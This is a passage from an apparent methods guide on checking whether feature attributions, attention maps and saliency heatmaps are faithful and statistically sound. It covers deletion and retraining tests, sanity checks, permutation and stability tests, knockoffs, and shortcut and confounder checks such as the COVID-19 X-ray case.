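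*Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) shows how far odd inputs can distort the scores. An added component detected whether a text was complete or cut, so the model's behaviour could be changed on cut texts only. On one task, the comprehensiveness of attention highlights rose from 0.13 to 0.61, while the model's F1 score (which combines precision and recall) on complete texts stayed at 58.2. Even the score for randomly chosen words rose from 0.05 to 0.65. This manipulation was deliberate, but an ordinary model can also respond to cut texts in ways unrelated to how it handles complete ones.

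The researcher must also decide whether to fill the gap with black, a blur, noise, or something plausible. According to *Back to the Baseline* (2025), this choice strongly affects how attribution methods rank in deletion tests. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) recomputes every method's score under one protocol, because scores also depend on the choice of images, the preprocessing and the step size. Deletion scores from different papers therefore can't be compared. For a single highlight, it is sensible to try two or three fillings and call the result undecided if the highlight beats random parts under only one of them.

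In a procedure called ROAR, for "remove and retrain", researchers delete the highlighted parts from all the training and test data, train a new model on what is left, and measure how far accuracy falls. Cut inputs are normal for the new model, but it may rely on different features from the original. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes a model that uses only the feature x1. If a model retrained without x1 reaches the same accuracy from x2, the test wrongly marks x1 as unimportant. Retraining tests how much information about the outcome remains in the data, which bears on the association claim, but it doesn't test what the original model relied on.

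Retraining can fail even as a measure of information. Li and colleagues perturbed 70 per cent of the pixels in every image of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. One version wiped out a central disc, and the other wiped out the centre plus a small piece of the edge chosen according to the class. Both destroyed the pictured object, yet the retrained models reached accuracies of 0.66 and 0.88. The second model scored higher because it had learned to recognise the class from which piece of the edge was missing.

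### Randomising the model's weights

Another test checks the method that produced the highlight. If a heatmap reflects what a network learned, erasing that learning should change the heatmap.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replaced the weights of image networks with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the heatmaps before and after. The heatmaps from plain gradients changed substantially, as did those from GradCAM, which makes a coarse heatmap from the last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation, which sets negative gradients to zero on their way back through the network, gave almost the same heatmap for a fully random network as for a trained one. Its heatmaps resembled the output of an edge detector, which outlines shapes without any training. People may have trusted the method because the outline of a bird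 looks like a good explanation of the label "bird".

With integrated gradients, the bird remained visible after several blocks of layers had been randomized, but the signs of the attributions were scrambled. When signs were included, the rank correlation with the original fell to about zero almost immediately. Someone comparing the two heatmaps by eye would miss this change because the method multiplies gradients by the input (minus the baseline), so the input's shape appears in the heatmap regardless of what the network has learned.

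Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95 per cent of the training set. These networks did no better than guessing on new images, but integrated gradients still traced the shapes of handwritten digits. The researchers thought an analyst could mistake such a heatmap for a legitimate one.

A follow-up, *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021), found that the output of every tested method that leaves gradients unmodified changes when the model's weights are randomized. Most current methods should therefore pass this test. The test can rule a method out, but passing it proves little, because a program that turned the weights into meaningless speckle would also pass.

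### Planting a feature known to matter

Real data include no record of which features matter, so Zhou and colleagues built data in which only one feature could be useful. They collected photographs of similar bird species and reassigned the labels by coip flip, so that nothing in the original photographs predicted them. More generally, if each label survives with probability r, a model using only the original features can't expect to exceed an accuracy of r or 1 − r, whichever is larger. They then altered the images that had one of the two new labels, for instance by adding a watermark or shifting the hue. A model that reaches 95 per cent accuracy on such data must be using the alteration, so nearly all of the attribution should fall on the altered region.

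They trained 100 models, and 70 passed 95 per cent. None of the five attribution methods consistently put nearly all its attribution in the right regions. SHAP did best, putting an average of 69 per cent in regions that covered 40 per cent of the image. A random heatmap would have put 40 per cent there. The methods often located a watermark when it was present but missed the place where its absence had decided the prediction. This weakness is worrying in medicine, where a prediction of "no pneumonia" rests largely on things that are absent.

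Planted features can also make a method look better than it is. *Feature salience* (2026) warns that artificial lesions that stand out from the surrounding tissue may inflate scores, because attribution methods tend to highlight whatever is visually conspicuous, informative or not. Li and colleagues demonstrated the problem with a dummy method that only marked the area where they knew the planted numbers would be. It ranked first on the planted data but last on ordinary photographs. Benchmark designers have begun to make the task harder. For example, *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) hides circles, squares and triangles, some of them very small, in crowded scenes from the *Where's Waldo?* books.

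Zhou and colleagues recommend a "dry run" before analysing the real model, which involves training a model that must use a known feature and checking whether the planned method finds it. A hospital worried about scanner marks could stamp faint marks on images with shuffled labels. *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* (2025) offers a way to score the result by treating the attribution as a search for the planted positions. It computes precision (the share of marked positions that are right) and recall (the share of right positions that are marked) at every threshold, then rescales the total so that random scores get 0 and perfect ones get 1. If the method misses a faint mark in the dry run, a clean heatmap on the real model doesn't show that the model ignores such marks.

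### The dispute over attention weights

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested whether attention weights explain a model's output, as people often assume. Their main models had an attention layer on top of an LSTM, an older type of network that here read the text in both directions and kept a running summary at each word. The tasks included judging film reviews and finding diagnoses in hospital notes.

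Jain and Wallace argued that if attention is faithful, it should agree with other measures of importance, and changing the attention weights should change the output. They found only weak agreement. On long film reviews, attention had an average rank correlation of 0.37 with gradients and about 0.3 with the effect of leaving out each word. On newsgroup posts, both correlations were around 0.1. They then shuffled the attention weights of each text 100 times, and the output often hardly changed. They also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while keeping the prediction nearly the same. In one negative review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the alternative weights highlighted "was", but the model's score was 0.01 with both.

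Shuffling did change the output for patients with diabetes, probably because a few words in their notes reveal the diagnosis. Attention also matched gradients much better, at about 0.65 on the long reviews, in a simpler model that processed each word separately. The weak results may therefore come from how an LSTM mixes information between words. Its summary at "was" already contains information from "waste" and other neighbours, so attention can shift between them with little effect on the output. The shuffling experiment tests whether the model relies on the attention weights, but someone reading a heatmap wants to know whether it relies on the highlighted words.

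Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlations but not the argument from alternative weights. No trained model had produced those weights, and a search that can adjust about 179 weights per review to preserve one number has a great deal of freedom. They also argued that a second explanation doesn't make the first one false. As a first test, they fixed all the weights to be equal. On two news tasks the F1 score barely fell (from 0.964 to 0.960 on one), so those models hardly needed attention and altering it could not show anything. On the diabetes task the score fell from 0.775 to 0.706.

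Next they trained complete models to imitate the original predictions while making the attention weights as different as possible from the original ones. This worked, though the resulting weights were less extreme than those Jain and Wallace had found by tampering. Finally, they imposed various sets of weights on a simple model that handles each word on its own. The table gives its F1 scores.

| Weights imposed | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short reviews | Long reviews |
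|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple model | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| From the original LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| From the imitating model | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original attention weights were the best guide for the second model on three of the four tasks, so they do contain information about which words matter. But this is closer to an association claim than to a reliance claim, because the second model's success with the weights doesn't show what the first model depended on. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that whether attention counts as an explanation depends on if one wants a plausible explanation or a faithful one, and they cautioned researchers who look to attention for faithful explanations.

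In a later planted-feature test, Zhou and colleagues gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every article to "the" in positive reviews and to "a" in negative ones. The model reached over 97 per cent accuracy, which it could only do by using the articles. Articles made up 7.9 per cent of the words and received 8.6 per cent of the attention, or 10.3 per cent on average over eleven training runs. Perhaps the LSTM had carried the information from the articles to other positions, but a person reading the heatmap would still have missed the only words that predicted the label.

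Both sides of the 2019 dispute studied LSTMs. Transformers mix information between positions again at every layer, so the same problem should apply to them at least as strongly. *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023) judged the debate unlikely to end soon. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) still describes raw attention as sometimes unfaithful to a language model's decisions, and considers variants that add gradients an improvement. Attention also conflicted with other importance measures in a study of ADHD, and biologists have tested attention heads in single-cell models by switching them off. The evidence supports using attention to suggest words or genes to test, but not as a substitute for testing them.

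### What an attribution cannot settle

Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem, mentioned earlier, explains why even a careful reading of SHAP or integrated gradients can't replace experiments on the model. It concerns how the output changes when one feature moves slightly from its current value. It covers methods that are complete (the attributions add up to the output's difference from the baseline) and linear (if the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each attribution depends only on that feature's function).

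It makes two main assumptions. The baseline must include values outside the small range in question, which a black image or a training set nearly always does. The class of possible models must also be flexible enough to behave in any given way inside that range and bend freely outside it, as neural networks can. Then any rule for deciding from the attribution alone whether the model is sensitive to the feature satisfies

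$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}$$

A coin flip achieves equality. Both quantities here refer to the worst case over all the models in the class.

An attribution can correctly explain the difference from the baseline and still be wrong for predicting the effect of a small change, as a model with one feature shows. The function used earlier to introduce integrated gradients climbs from 0 to 1 and then levels off. On its flat part the attribution is 1, although small changes there do nothing. Now suppose that the output is 0 at the baseline, dips below zero and climbs steeply back through 0 at the current value. Completeness requires the attribution to be 0, although small changes there have a large effect. Checking that the attributions add up correctly doesn't help, since complete methods pass that check trivially, as Sarpong and Commey observe.

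The problem might be less severe in real networks than in the worst case, and it disappears for linear models. So Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments on eight standard data sets, with ten networks for each. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance in almost all of the experiments, both at detecting sensitivity and at predicting whether raising a feature would raise the output. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was near chance on images.

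Their remedy is to vary the feature directly and watch the output. If the output moves by more than a set amount, the model is sensitive to the feature, so this test never gives a false positive. It can miss sensitivity if it tries too few values. Suppose the output can't change faster than the input, and a researcher wants to detect a change of more than 0.01 in the output when a feature moves by up to 0.05. By their formula, five random tries catch 92 per cent of such cases for a single feature. Ten pixels that may act together need roughly 20,000 runs to catch over 90 per cent, and in the worst case the number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features. Testing a specific feature, such as the scanner mark, therefore takes few runs, but searching a whole image with no candidate in mind is infeasible. Attribution methods can still help by suggesting which features to test.

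### When methods disagree

The same approach works when two methods highlight different things. Suppose SHAP and attention each pick eight words in each of 200 reviews. Deleting SHAP's words lowers the average probability by 0.21, deleting attention's words lowers it by 0.07, and deleting random words lowers it by 0.06. This is evidence that the model relies on SHAP's words, but almost no evidence that it relies on attention's, and it doesn't require deciding which method is better in general. The two sets must be the same size. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions* notes that some methods spread their scores over many words and others over few, which can by itself affect the result. If deleting each set lowers the probability more than deleting random words does, the model may be using both, and deleting them together would show how much their effects overlap.

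*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) used SHAP to score 116 features that a sparse autoencoder had found inside a language model, then adjusted each feature inside the network to measure its real effect. For a linear predictor, SHAP's importance scores correlated with the size of the effects at 0.256, which is better than chance but weak. The correlation between SHAP's signs and the direction of the effects was −0.054, indistinguishable from zero, while the predictor's own weights did much better on direction, at 0.410. The correlation for importance was weaker when features were adjusted at every token instead of only at the last one, which was the token SHAP had scored. On this evidence, a SHAP ranking is a reasonable way to choose which internal features to test first, but SHAP's signs shouldn't be reported as findings.

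## Testing whether the pattern is stable and more than chance

A model can rely on a gene that has nothing to do with the disease. In any small group of patients, some genes differ between the sick and the healthy by chance, and a flexible model will use them. A perturbation test would confirm that the model depends on those genes, even though they don't predict the disease in other patients. The claim that a gene is associated with the disease therefore needs its own checks, starting with whether chance alone could have produced the pattern.

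### Ranking and testing on the same patients

Suppose a laboratory measures 1,000 genes in 20 patients who responded to a drug and 20 who didn't, and none of the genes is related to the response. An analyst ranks the genes by how strongly they differ between the two groups, keeps the top ten and computes an ordinary p-value for each, which is the chance of a difference at least that large if the gene is unrelated to the response. The p-values of unrelated, independent genes are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the smallest of 1,000 averages about 0.001 and the tenth smallest about 0.01. All ten will almost certainly be significant at the 5 per cent level.

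Combining the genes makes the result look even better. If she standardises the ten genes and adds them up, with a minus sign for those that are lower in responders, the total separates the same 40 patients with an AUROC of about 0.98. In new patients, the AUROC would average 0.5. An ordinary p-value is valid only for a gene she chose without looking at these patients' responses, and she chose these ten because their p-values were small. The same inflation occurs when a neural network ranks the genes, but the amount of inflation is then much harder to calculate.

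### Holding some patients back

The usual remedy is data splitting. The analyst picks her ten genes using 20 of the patients and tests them on the other 20. Each irrelevant gene now has a 5 per cent chance of passing, so on average one passes in every two studies. Lowering the threshold to 0.005 for each gene keeps the chance of even one false pass at or below 5 per cent. If patients contribute several samples each, all of a patient's samples have to go in the same half.

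Splitting makes real effects harder to find. If a gene's average differs between the groups by one standard deviation, a test at the 5 per cent threshold detects it 87 per cent of the time with 40 patients but only 56 per cent of the time with 20. The gene also has to reach the top ten in the other half, where chance differences are larger. Arguably the worst problem, according to Allen and colleagues, is that another random split might produce a different list of genes. An analyst who tries several splits and reports the best one is again selecting a result that may be due to chance.

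It's also unclear how to test a list of genes as a whole. She can train a model on only those genes and measure its accuracy on the held-back patients, but Allen and colleagues point out that nobody knows what accuracy is good enough, since a model trained on all the genes may do better. As in the deletion tests, she can at least check whether the list does better than random lists of the same length.

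Another approach uses all the data and corrects the p-value for the selection. *Valid P-Value for Deep Learning-Driven Salient Region* (2023) does this when comparing a highlighted region of an image with a reference image. It calculates how often a difference as large as the observed one would occur among noisy versions of the image in which the network would have highlighted the same region. *Statistical Test for Attention Map in Vision Transformer* (2024) applies the same idea to attention. If there is no real difference, such a p-value falls below 0.05 in exactly 5 per cent of cases, despite the selection. However, the approach requires a statistical model of the noise, and a region that is significant in one image may not be associated with a disease across patients.

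### Rerunning the analysis on shuffled labels

A permutation null shows what the whole analysis produces when there is nothing to find.

1. Choose one number that sums up the result, such as the AUROC on held-back patients, and compute it on the real data.
2. Shuffle the outcomes among the patients. Each patient keeps his or her own gene measurements, so the genes still rise and fall together, but any link between them and the outcome is now accidental.
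3. Repeat the whole analysis on the shuffled data and compute the same number.
4. Do steps 2 and 3 B times, and count the b shuffled runs that match or beat the real one.

The p-value is

$$p=\frac{1+b}{1+B}$$

If 12 of 999 shuffled runs match or beat the real one, p is (12 + 1)/(999 + 1), or 0.013. Both counts include the real run because, if the genes have nothing to do with the outcome, it is equally likely to rank anywhere among all the runs, real and shuffled. The p-value therefore can't be zero, and with 99 shuffles it can't be below 0.01.

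The third step is easy to get wrong. Suppose the analyst with the noise genes keeps the same ten genes, shuffles the labels and refits only the plus and minus signs. Her shuffled runs reach an AUROC of about 0.7, so the real 0.98 looks far better than chance and p takes its lowest possible value. If she instead picks a new top ten in every shuffle, the shuffled runs also reach about 0.98, which shows that her real result is about what chance would produce.

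For the same reason, tuning (choosing settings such as the size of the network) has to be repeated in every shuffled run, as does early stopping, which halts training when the score on a set of validation patients peaks. Both pick the version of the model that looks best on some patients, so the comparison is fair only if the shuffled runs include the same selection. Informal choices are harder to repeat. For example, if the analyst dropped two odd-looking patients after seeing a first result, a script won't reproduce that judgment in each of 999 shuffled runs.

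A significant AUROC shows only that the model learned something about the outcome, and some of the genes it highlights may still be noise. Testing a single gene that she picked for its high importance score requires a stricter comparison, with the highest score of any gene in each shuffled run, because her gene had the highest score of 1,000. The computing time can also be prohibitive. If one complete run takes an hour, 999 shuffles take about six weeks on one machine.

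### Stability selection

A real pattern should also reappear when the set of patients changes a little. Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2008), in *Stability Selection*, proposed drawing a random half of the samples, running a selection method on it, and repeating this for about 100 random halves. The researcher keeps the features selected in at least a chosen share of the halves, say 90 per cent. The method could be the Lasso, or it could be training a new network each time and selecting the 30 features with the highest attributions. Some researchers use the bootstrap instead, which resamples with replacement, as in a study of Alzheimer's disease.

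Under certain assumptions, the number of mistakes has a known limit:

$$E[V]\le\frac{q^2}{(2t-1)\,m}$$

V is the number of irrelevant features among those kept, and E[V] is its average over many repetitions of the study. The method selects q features from each half on average, m is the total number of features, and the threshold t must be above ½. With 1,000 features, 30 selected from each half and a threshold of 0.9, the limit on E[V] is 900/800, or about 1.1 irrelevant features.

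An irrelevant feature has a probability of at most q/m, here 0.03, of being selected from one half of the patients. The other half contains different patients, so the probability of being selected from both is at most 0.03², or 0.0009. A feature selected from 90 per cent of halves must be selected from both halves in at least 80 per cent of pairs, which gives the 2t − 1 in the formula. Since an irrelevant feature is selected from both halves in at most 0.0009 of pairs on average, the probability that this share reaches 0.8 is at most 0.0009/0.8. Multiplying by 1,000 features gives the limit of 1.1. Because q is squared, selecting 100 features from each half raises the limit to 12.5.

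The samples have to be independent, and the selection method has to do no worse than random guessing, which Meinshausen and Bühlmann call quite harmless. The remaining assumption, exchangeability, is more demanding because it requires all irrelevant features to be equally easy to select. Genes often violate this, because an irrelevant gene that rises and falls with a real cause is much more likely to be selected than one that doesn't. Meinshausen and Bühlmann say that nobody can guarantee exchangeability in real data, but report that the limit held very well in their numerical examples.

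*Variable selection with error control* (2011) gives limits for a version that always uses both halves of each split. According to *Loss-guided Stability Selection* (2022), these limits require neither exchangeability nor the assumption about guessing. But they apply to a different quantity, the number of kept features that the method would rarely select from a random half, so an irrelevant feature that the method selects often doesn't count as an error.

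Meinshausen and Bühlmann tested their procedure on 115 samples of a bacterium that makes vitamin B2, with measurements of 4,088 genes. They shuffled all but six of the genes across the samples, so only those six could be truly related to vitamin production. A Lasso tuned for prediction by cross-validation included 14 of the shuffled genes. When they ranked genes by how often the Lasso selected them across subsamples, the top four were all unshuffled. All six unshuffled genes ranked highest when the Lasso also penalised each gene by a randomly varying amount. The six came from the 200 genes most strongly associated with vitamin production, so weaker signals would have been harder to recover. Running the Lasso on 100 subsamples takes only about three times as much computing as ten-fold cross-validation, but a large neural network would have to be trained 100 times.

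### Controlling the share of false discoveries

A biologist who can test 50 genes may not mind if five of them are false leads. She can control the false discovery rate, the average share of false findings in a list, instead of the total number of false findings.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the p-values of all m genes from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most kr/m, and keeps the first k genes. Here r is the false discovery rate she will accept. With 1,000 genes and r = 0.1, she keeps 40 if the fortieth p-value is at most 0.004 and no later one meets its limit. Irrelevant genes alone would produce about four p-values that small, which is a tenth of 40. The procedure keeps the expected share of false discoveries at or below r if the p-values are independent or have some kinds of positive correlation. She has to enter all 1,000 p-values,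 because entering only the ten that a model highlighted would repeat the error of the noise example. Given all 1,000 noise genes, the procedure would select any genes in at most 10 per cent of studies.

Neural networks don't provide a p-value for each feature. The knockoff method avoids the need for one by giving every gene an artificial competitor. Without looking at the outcome, the researcher generates a copy of each gene, called its knockoff, which correlates with the other genes just as the original does. Swapping any gene with its knockoff must leave the joint distribution of all the measurements unchanged. She trains the model on genes and knockoffs together and computes W_j, the importance of gene j minus the importance of its knockoff. If gene j adds nothing to what the other genes reveal about the outcome, W_j is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of large negative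 differences therefore estimates how many of the large positive ones are false. She looks for the smallest cutoff c that satisfies

$$\frac{1+\#\{j:W_j\le -c\}}{\#\{j:W_j\ge c\}}\le r$$

and keeps the genes with W_j of at least c. If 50 genes beat their knockoffs by at least c and four knockoffs beat their genes by as much, the ratio is 5/50, which just meets a rate of 0.1.

A shuffled copy of each gene would not work as a competitor, because shuffling breaks the gene's correlation with its neighbours, and an irrelevant gene next to a real cause would easily beat its copy. Knockoffs are difficult to make because the researcher has to know or estimate how all the genes vary together. When two genes are almost identical, their knockoffs have to be almost identical to them, so neither gene clearly beats its knockoff. Knockoffs are also random, so a second draw can select different genes. And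 because the top of the fraction is at least 1, the method selects either at least ten genes or none when the rate is set to 0.1.

### Whether one feature really outranks the next

Researchers often follow up the top few features, so the ranking matters more than the scores. Because SHAP scores are estimates from a random sample, a second run on the same prediction can change the ranking. *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* (Goldwasser and Hooker, 2024) develops tests for whether the ranking would stay the same with unlimited sampling.

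In the simplest case, only the second-ranked feature could plausibly belong in first place, so the test divides the gap between the top two scores by the standard error of that gap. Suppose a credit model gives income a score of 0.30 and savings 0.26, each with a standard error of 0.015. The gap of 0.04 is 1.89 times its standard error, just short of the 1.96 needed for a 5 per cent error rate, so the analyst can't say that income matters more to this prediction. Four times as many samples would halve the standard errors. If the scores stayed the same, the gap would then be 3.77 times its standard error, well above the threshold. To check a longer ranking, the analyst works down from the top and stops at the first feature that the test can't separate from those below. A variant tests whether the top five features, say, are the right five in any order.

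Goldwasser and Hooker tried this on neural networks trained on five data sets, using 30 inputs from each. On German credit records, they couldn't verify even the top-ranked feature for more than a quarter of the inputs at the 5 per cent level. The theory assumes the scores are independent and roughly normal, which isn't always true, but the error rates stayed within the guaranteed limits in all 60 combinations of settings they tried. The model stays fixed during the tests, so a verified ranking may still change when someone retrains it.

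### Variation between training runs and between models

Training a neural network involves chance. A number called the random seed determines the starting weights and the order in which the network sees the data. Networks trained with different seeds can be equally accurate but use different features. Training on different patients adds more variation.

Gan, Zikry and Allen (2025), in *Are machine learning interpretations reliable?*, measured how much feature rankings change when a model trains on a different random part of the same data. They used many tabular datasets and repeated each analysis 100 times. One of their measures, average overlap, is the average share of features that two rankings have in common among the top one, the top two and so on. For the rankings (G, H, K) and (H, G, L), the shares are 0, 1 and 2/3, so the average overlap is 0.56.

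The rankings were generally less stable than the predictions. On one set of DNA data, the importance scores from a random forest (a model that averages many decision trees) had an overlap above 0.9, while every other method scored below 0.3. No method was the most stable in every case, and simple models weren't reliably more stable than complex ones. Models with similar accuracy often differed widely in stability. Within a given data set, more accurate methods were generally not more stable, so accurate models still need a stability check. There were two exceptions, one of which arose because neural networks scored poorly on both accuracy and stability.

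For the leukaemia model, a researcher could train 20 models with different seeds and different random subsets of patients, perhaps using several types of model. She would keep those whose accuracy comes within a margin she set beforehand, and count how many rank gene G among their top 30. If 19 of 20 do, the finding doesn't depend on one lucky run. If only six do, the data allow accurate predictions with or without G, and an explanation of any one model would not have shown this.

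### Freezing the findings before testing them

*XAI-REFINE* (Qiao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) combines several of these ideas in a system that explains and then revises a brain-age model, which predicts a person's age from a brain scan taken at rest. The data are 1,297 scans of 613 people aged 50 to 84, and each scan gives the strength of 3,240 connections between brain regions.

Qiao and colleagues trained the network with five seeds and took the 1 per cent of connections with the highest average attribution. A connection became a claim only if at least four of the five networks agreed on whether strengthening it raised or lowered the predicted age. In a perturbation test, they then strengthened and weakened each connection slightly and removed claims for which the prediction didn't move as stated. They tested the final list by training five more networks with new seeds and examining them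 on 92 people whose scans weren't used in training or in finding the claims. They counted a claim as confirmed if the connection was in the new network's top 5 per cent and had the same direction.

| Source of the claims | Claims | Share confirmed | Share of tests in which the prediction moved as claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 33 | 0.11 | 0.61 |
| Agreement among five networks | 32 | 0.45 | 0.77 |
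| Agreement plus the perturbation test | 29 | 0.65 | 0.85 |

A random connection with a random direction would pass about 2.5 per cent of the time, so even the single network did better than chance. But nearly nine in ten of its claims failed in a typical new network, and a scientist who trains one model and publishes its heatmap is in the same position. The 0.11 pass rate comes from one seed, and another might have done better or worse. With every filter applied, about a third of the claims still failed.

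All ten networks apparently learned from the same 429 people, so repeating the training doesn't show what would happen with different training subjects. Qiao and colleagues also tested simpler models, and several had perfect confirmation scores, partly because training them again with a new seed gives exactly the same model. XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, had a confirmation score of 1.00, but its predictions moved as claimed in only 13 per cent of tests. Some of that failure may come from the test itself, since a decision tree's output changes in steps and a small change in the input often doesn't affect it.

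The next stage compares each claim with published research. An automated agent searches the literature without access to the direction of the association the model found. For example, if the model's predicted age rises with the strength of a hippocampal connection, the agent receives only the question of how that connection changes with age. This makes it harder to search selectively for agreement. When Qiao and colleagues revealed the direction and reran the whole system, the confirmation rate fell from 0.65 to 0.45, though removing other components caused similar drops.

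One reviewer audited 37 of the system's literature records, reading the evidence before seeing the model's claim. The reviewer agreed with the system about the state of the evidence in 31 cases, but judged the published evidence insufficient to answer the question in 26 of the 37. The reviewer rejected five of the system's revisions, all of which were more specific than the evidence supported, such as requiring every individual to follow a trend that studies had found only in group averages.

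The system then retrains the model to agree with the literature, so the model's highlights can't count as independent support for published findings. The confirmation rates in the table come from a model after six rounds of this retraining, and the original model scored 0.40. Some of the improvement may have come from pushing every run towards the same targets. The predictions also remained only modestly accurate, with an average error of 4.4 years, when always guessing the average age would probably miss by about five. Qiao and colleagues studied one cohort, chose the audited records deliberately instead of at random, and say that agreement with the literature is neither causal nor clinical validation.

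### When stability misleads

Correlated features can make a real pattern look unstable. Suppose two genes carry almost the same information about a disease, and each time the Lasso is run on a random half of the patients, it picks one of the two more or less by luck. It then selects each gene about 50 per cent of the time, so a threshold of 90 per cent removes both. With five such genes, the rate for each falls to about 20 per cent. Meinshausen and Bühlmann note that a researcher can count how often the method selects at least one member of a group, which here would be every time. She should define the groups before looking at the results. The finding is then about the group, and identifying the responsible gene takes an experiment.

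Conversely, a pattern can be stable without being real in the sense the researcher cares about. Allen and colleagues give the example of a linear model that fits the data badly, which can select the same wrong features from every subsample. Two unsuitable methods can also each be perfectly stable yet disagree with each other.

A shortcut can pass every check in this group even if the model fits well. In the invented hospital, the scanner mark is associated with pneumonia in the held-back patients and in every random half of the data. Shuffling the labels destroys that association, so the real result is much stronger than the shuffled ones. Networks trained with ten different seeds would probably all learn to use the mark. Collecting data from more patients at the same hospital would make the p-value even smaller.

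## Ruling out shortcuts, confounders and simpler explanations

The leukaemia model could highlight gene G for a reason that has nothing to do with the drug. Suppose most of the patients who responded came from a hospital that freezes blood samples within an hour, and most of the others came from one that sends samples by overnight courier. If G becomes more active in cells left at room temperature, its activity will be higher in the samples from patients who didn't respond. A perturbation test will confirm that the model uses G. The difference will appear in nearly every random half of the patients, and shuffling the labels will destroy it. G would pass the same tests if it caused resistance, so they can't distinguish between the two explanations.

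The delay is a confounder, a third factor that makes a pattern and an outcome correlate although neither affects the other. Biologists call this a batch effect when the factor is a difference between batches, the groups of samples that a laboratory processed together. A model that predicts from such a difference is using a shortcut. To tell a shortcut from a real finding, the researcher needs a test on which the two would give different results.

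### Listing the rival causes

She can't test a rival explanation she hasn't thought of, so she should start with a written list. She could build it by following a single patient from the first appointment to the final row in the data file and asking at each step whether people with and without the outcome went through it differently. Who referred the patient, and to which hospital? Which machine took the measurement? How long did the sample wait? (The wait alone can change the lengths of DNA fragments in blood.) Who assigned the label, and what else could that person see?

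The way people are selected for a dataset can also create misleading patterns. Suppose a hospital admits people who have either pneumonia or a broken hip, and few have both. Among its patients, an intact hip predicts pneumonia, even if the two conditions are unrelated in the town's population. A model trained to detect pneumonia from these patients' full-body scans could highlight the hip, and adding more data from the same hospital would not correct this.

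A rival factor can explain a highlighted pattern only if it is associated with the outcome and leaves a trace in the input. The researcher can check the first condition by predicting the outcome from that factor alone, and the second by training a network to predict the factor from the input. Software can suggest other factors to check. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* describes AutoQC, a free set of tools that summarises a large X-ray collection before model training and flags images for human review.

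### Testing where the rival is absent or reversed

In the invented hospital, a high overall AUROC can hide weak performance within each scanner. Suppose the model scores every marked X-ray above every unmarked one, but has an AUROC of only 0.60 among images from the same scanner. In 54 per cent of the pairs that AUROC compares, only the patient with pneumonia has the mark, so the model ranks them correctly. In 4 per cent, only the patient without pneumonia has it, so the model ranks them wrongly. In the remaining 42 per cent, both images come from the same scanner. The overall AUROC is therefore 0.54 + 0.42 × 0.60, or 0.79. Testing each scanner separately rules out the mark as an explanation for the model's performance and gives the AUROC of 0.60.

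An engineer can also reverse the association between the mark and pneumonia. She keeps 180 of 1,000 held-back images: 10 marked and 80 unmarked with pneumonia, and 80 marked and 10 unmarked without it. The same model now has an AUROC of 0.13. This test is more revealing than making the mark useless, which leaves any weak model with a score near 0.5. Only a model that relies on the mark scores far below 0.5 when the association is reversed.

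New hospitals provide a natural version of this test. The best-known example comes from the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic, when several groups reported networks that detected the disease on chest X-rays with high accuracy. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt such models and noticed that the positive and negative images came from different places. The positives were 408 X-rays, many cropped from figures in scientific papers, while the 112,120 negatives came from one American hospital. Janizek told the Allen School (2021), his computer science department, that this was "worst-case confounding", because any difference between the two collections predicts the disease perfectly.

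The models did well on held-out images from the same collections, but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. DeGrave and colleagues then tested whether something other than shortcuts could explain the loss. Simpler models lost as much performance. Some of the Spanish patients had a positive laboratory test but perhaps no visible disease. The researchers therefore counted as positive only those in whom a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19, but the gap remained. Models trained on the Spanish images and tested on the original collections also did badly, which was surprising because the Spanish positives and negatives came from the same region.

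The heatmaps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also often highlighted arrows, image edges, the diaphragm, the outline of the heart and the letters that radiographers place on an image to mark left or right. On one positive image, the brightest areas were the bottom corners.

DeGrave and colleagues tested these highlights by editing the images. They swapped the left–right markers between a COVID-positive and a COVID-negative X-ray. The model's predicted odds of COVID-19 rose about a millionfold for the negative image and fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive one. They also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None of these swaps lowered the positive image's odds as much, and only four raised the negative image's odds more. Moving the shoulders in a negative image to the top corners, where they tended to appear in positive images, also raised the odds.

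Testing on external data reveals only the shortcuts that fail there. Networks could recognise a patient's sex, and whether the X-ray beam had entered from the front or the back, at both the old and new hospitals. If either correlates with COVID-19 in the same way in both places, a model can use it and still pass the external test. DeGrave and colleagues concluded that only a minority of their models' performance came from real signs of disease. In Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, they advise that every hospital in a study should contribute both positive and negative cases, which would at least prevent a model from identifying COVID-19 from the hospital alone.

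A model with a good external AUROC can still fail in practice, because AUROC measures how well the model ranks patients and doesn't depend on the threshold at which it reports a finding. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained two networks at one American hospital and tested them at Stanford and in Hanoi. At Stanford, one of the networks still had an AUROC above 0.82 for fluid in the lungs. But at the threshold set at the original hospital, the share of patients with this condition that it caught fell from 42 per cent to under 1 per cent.

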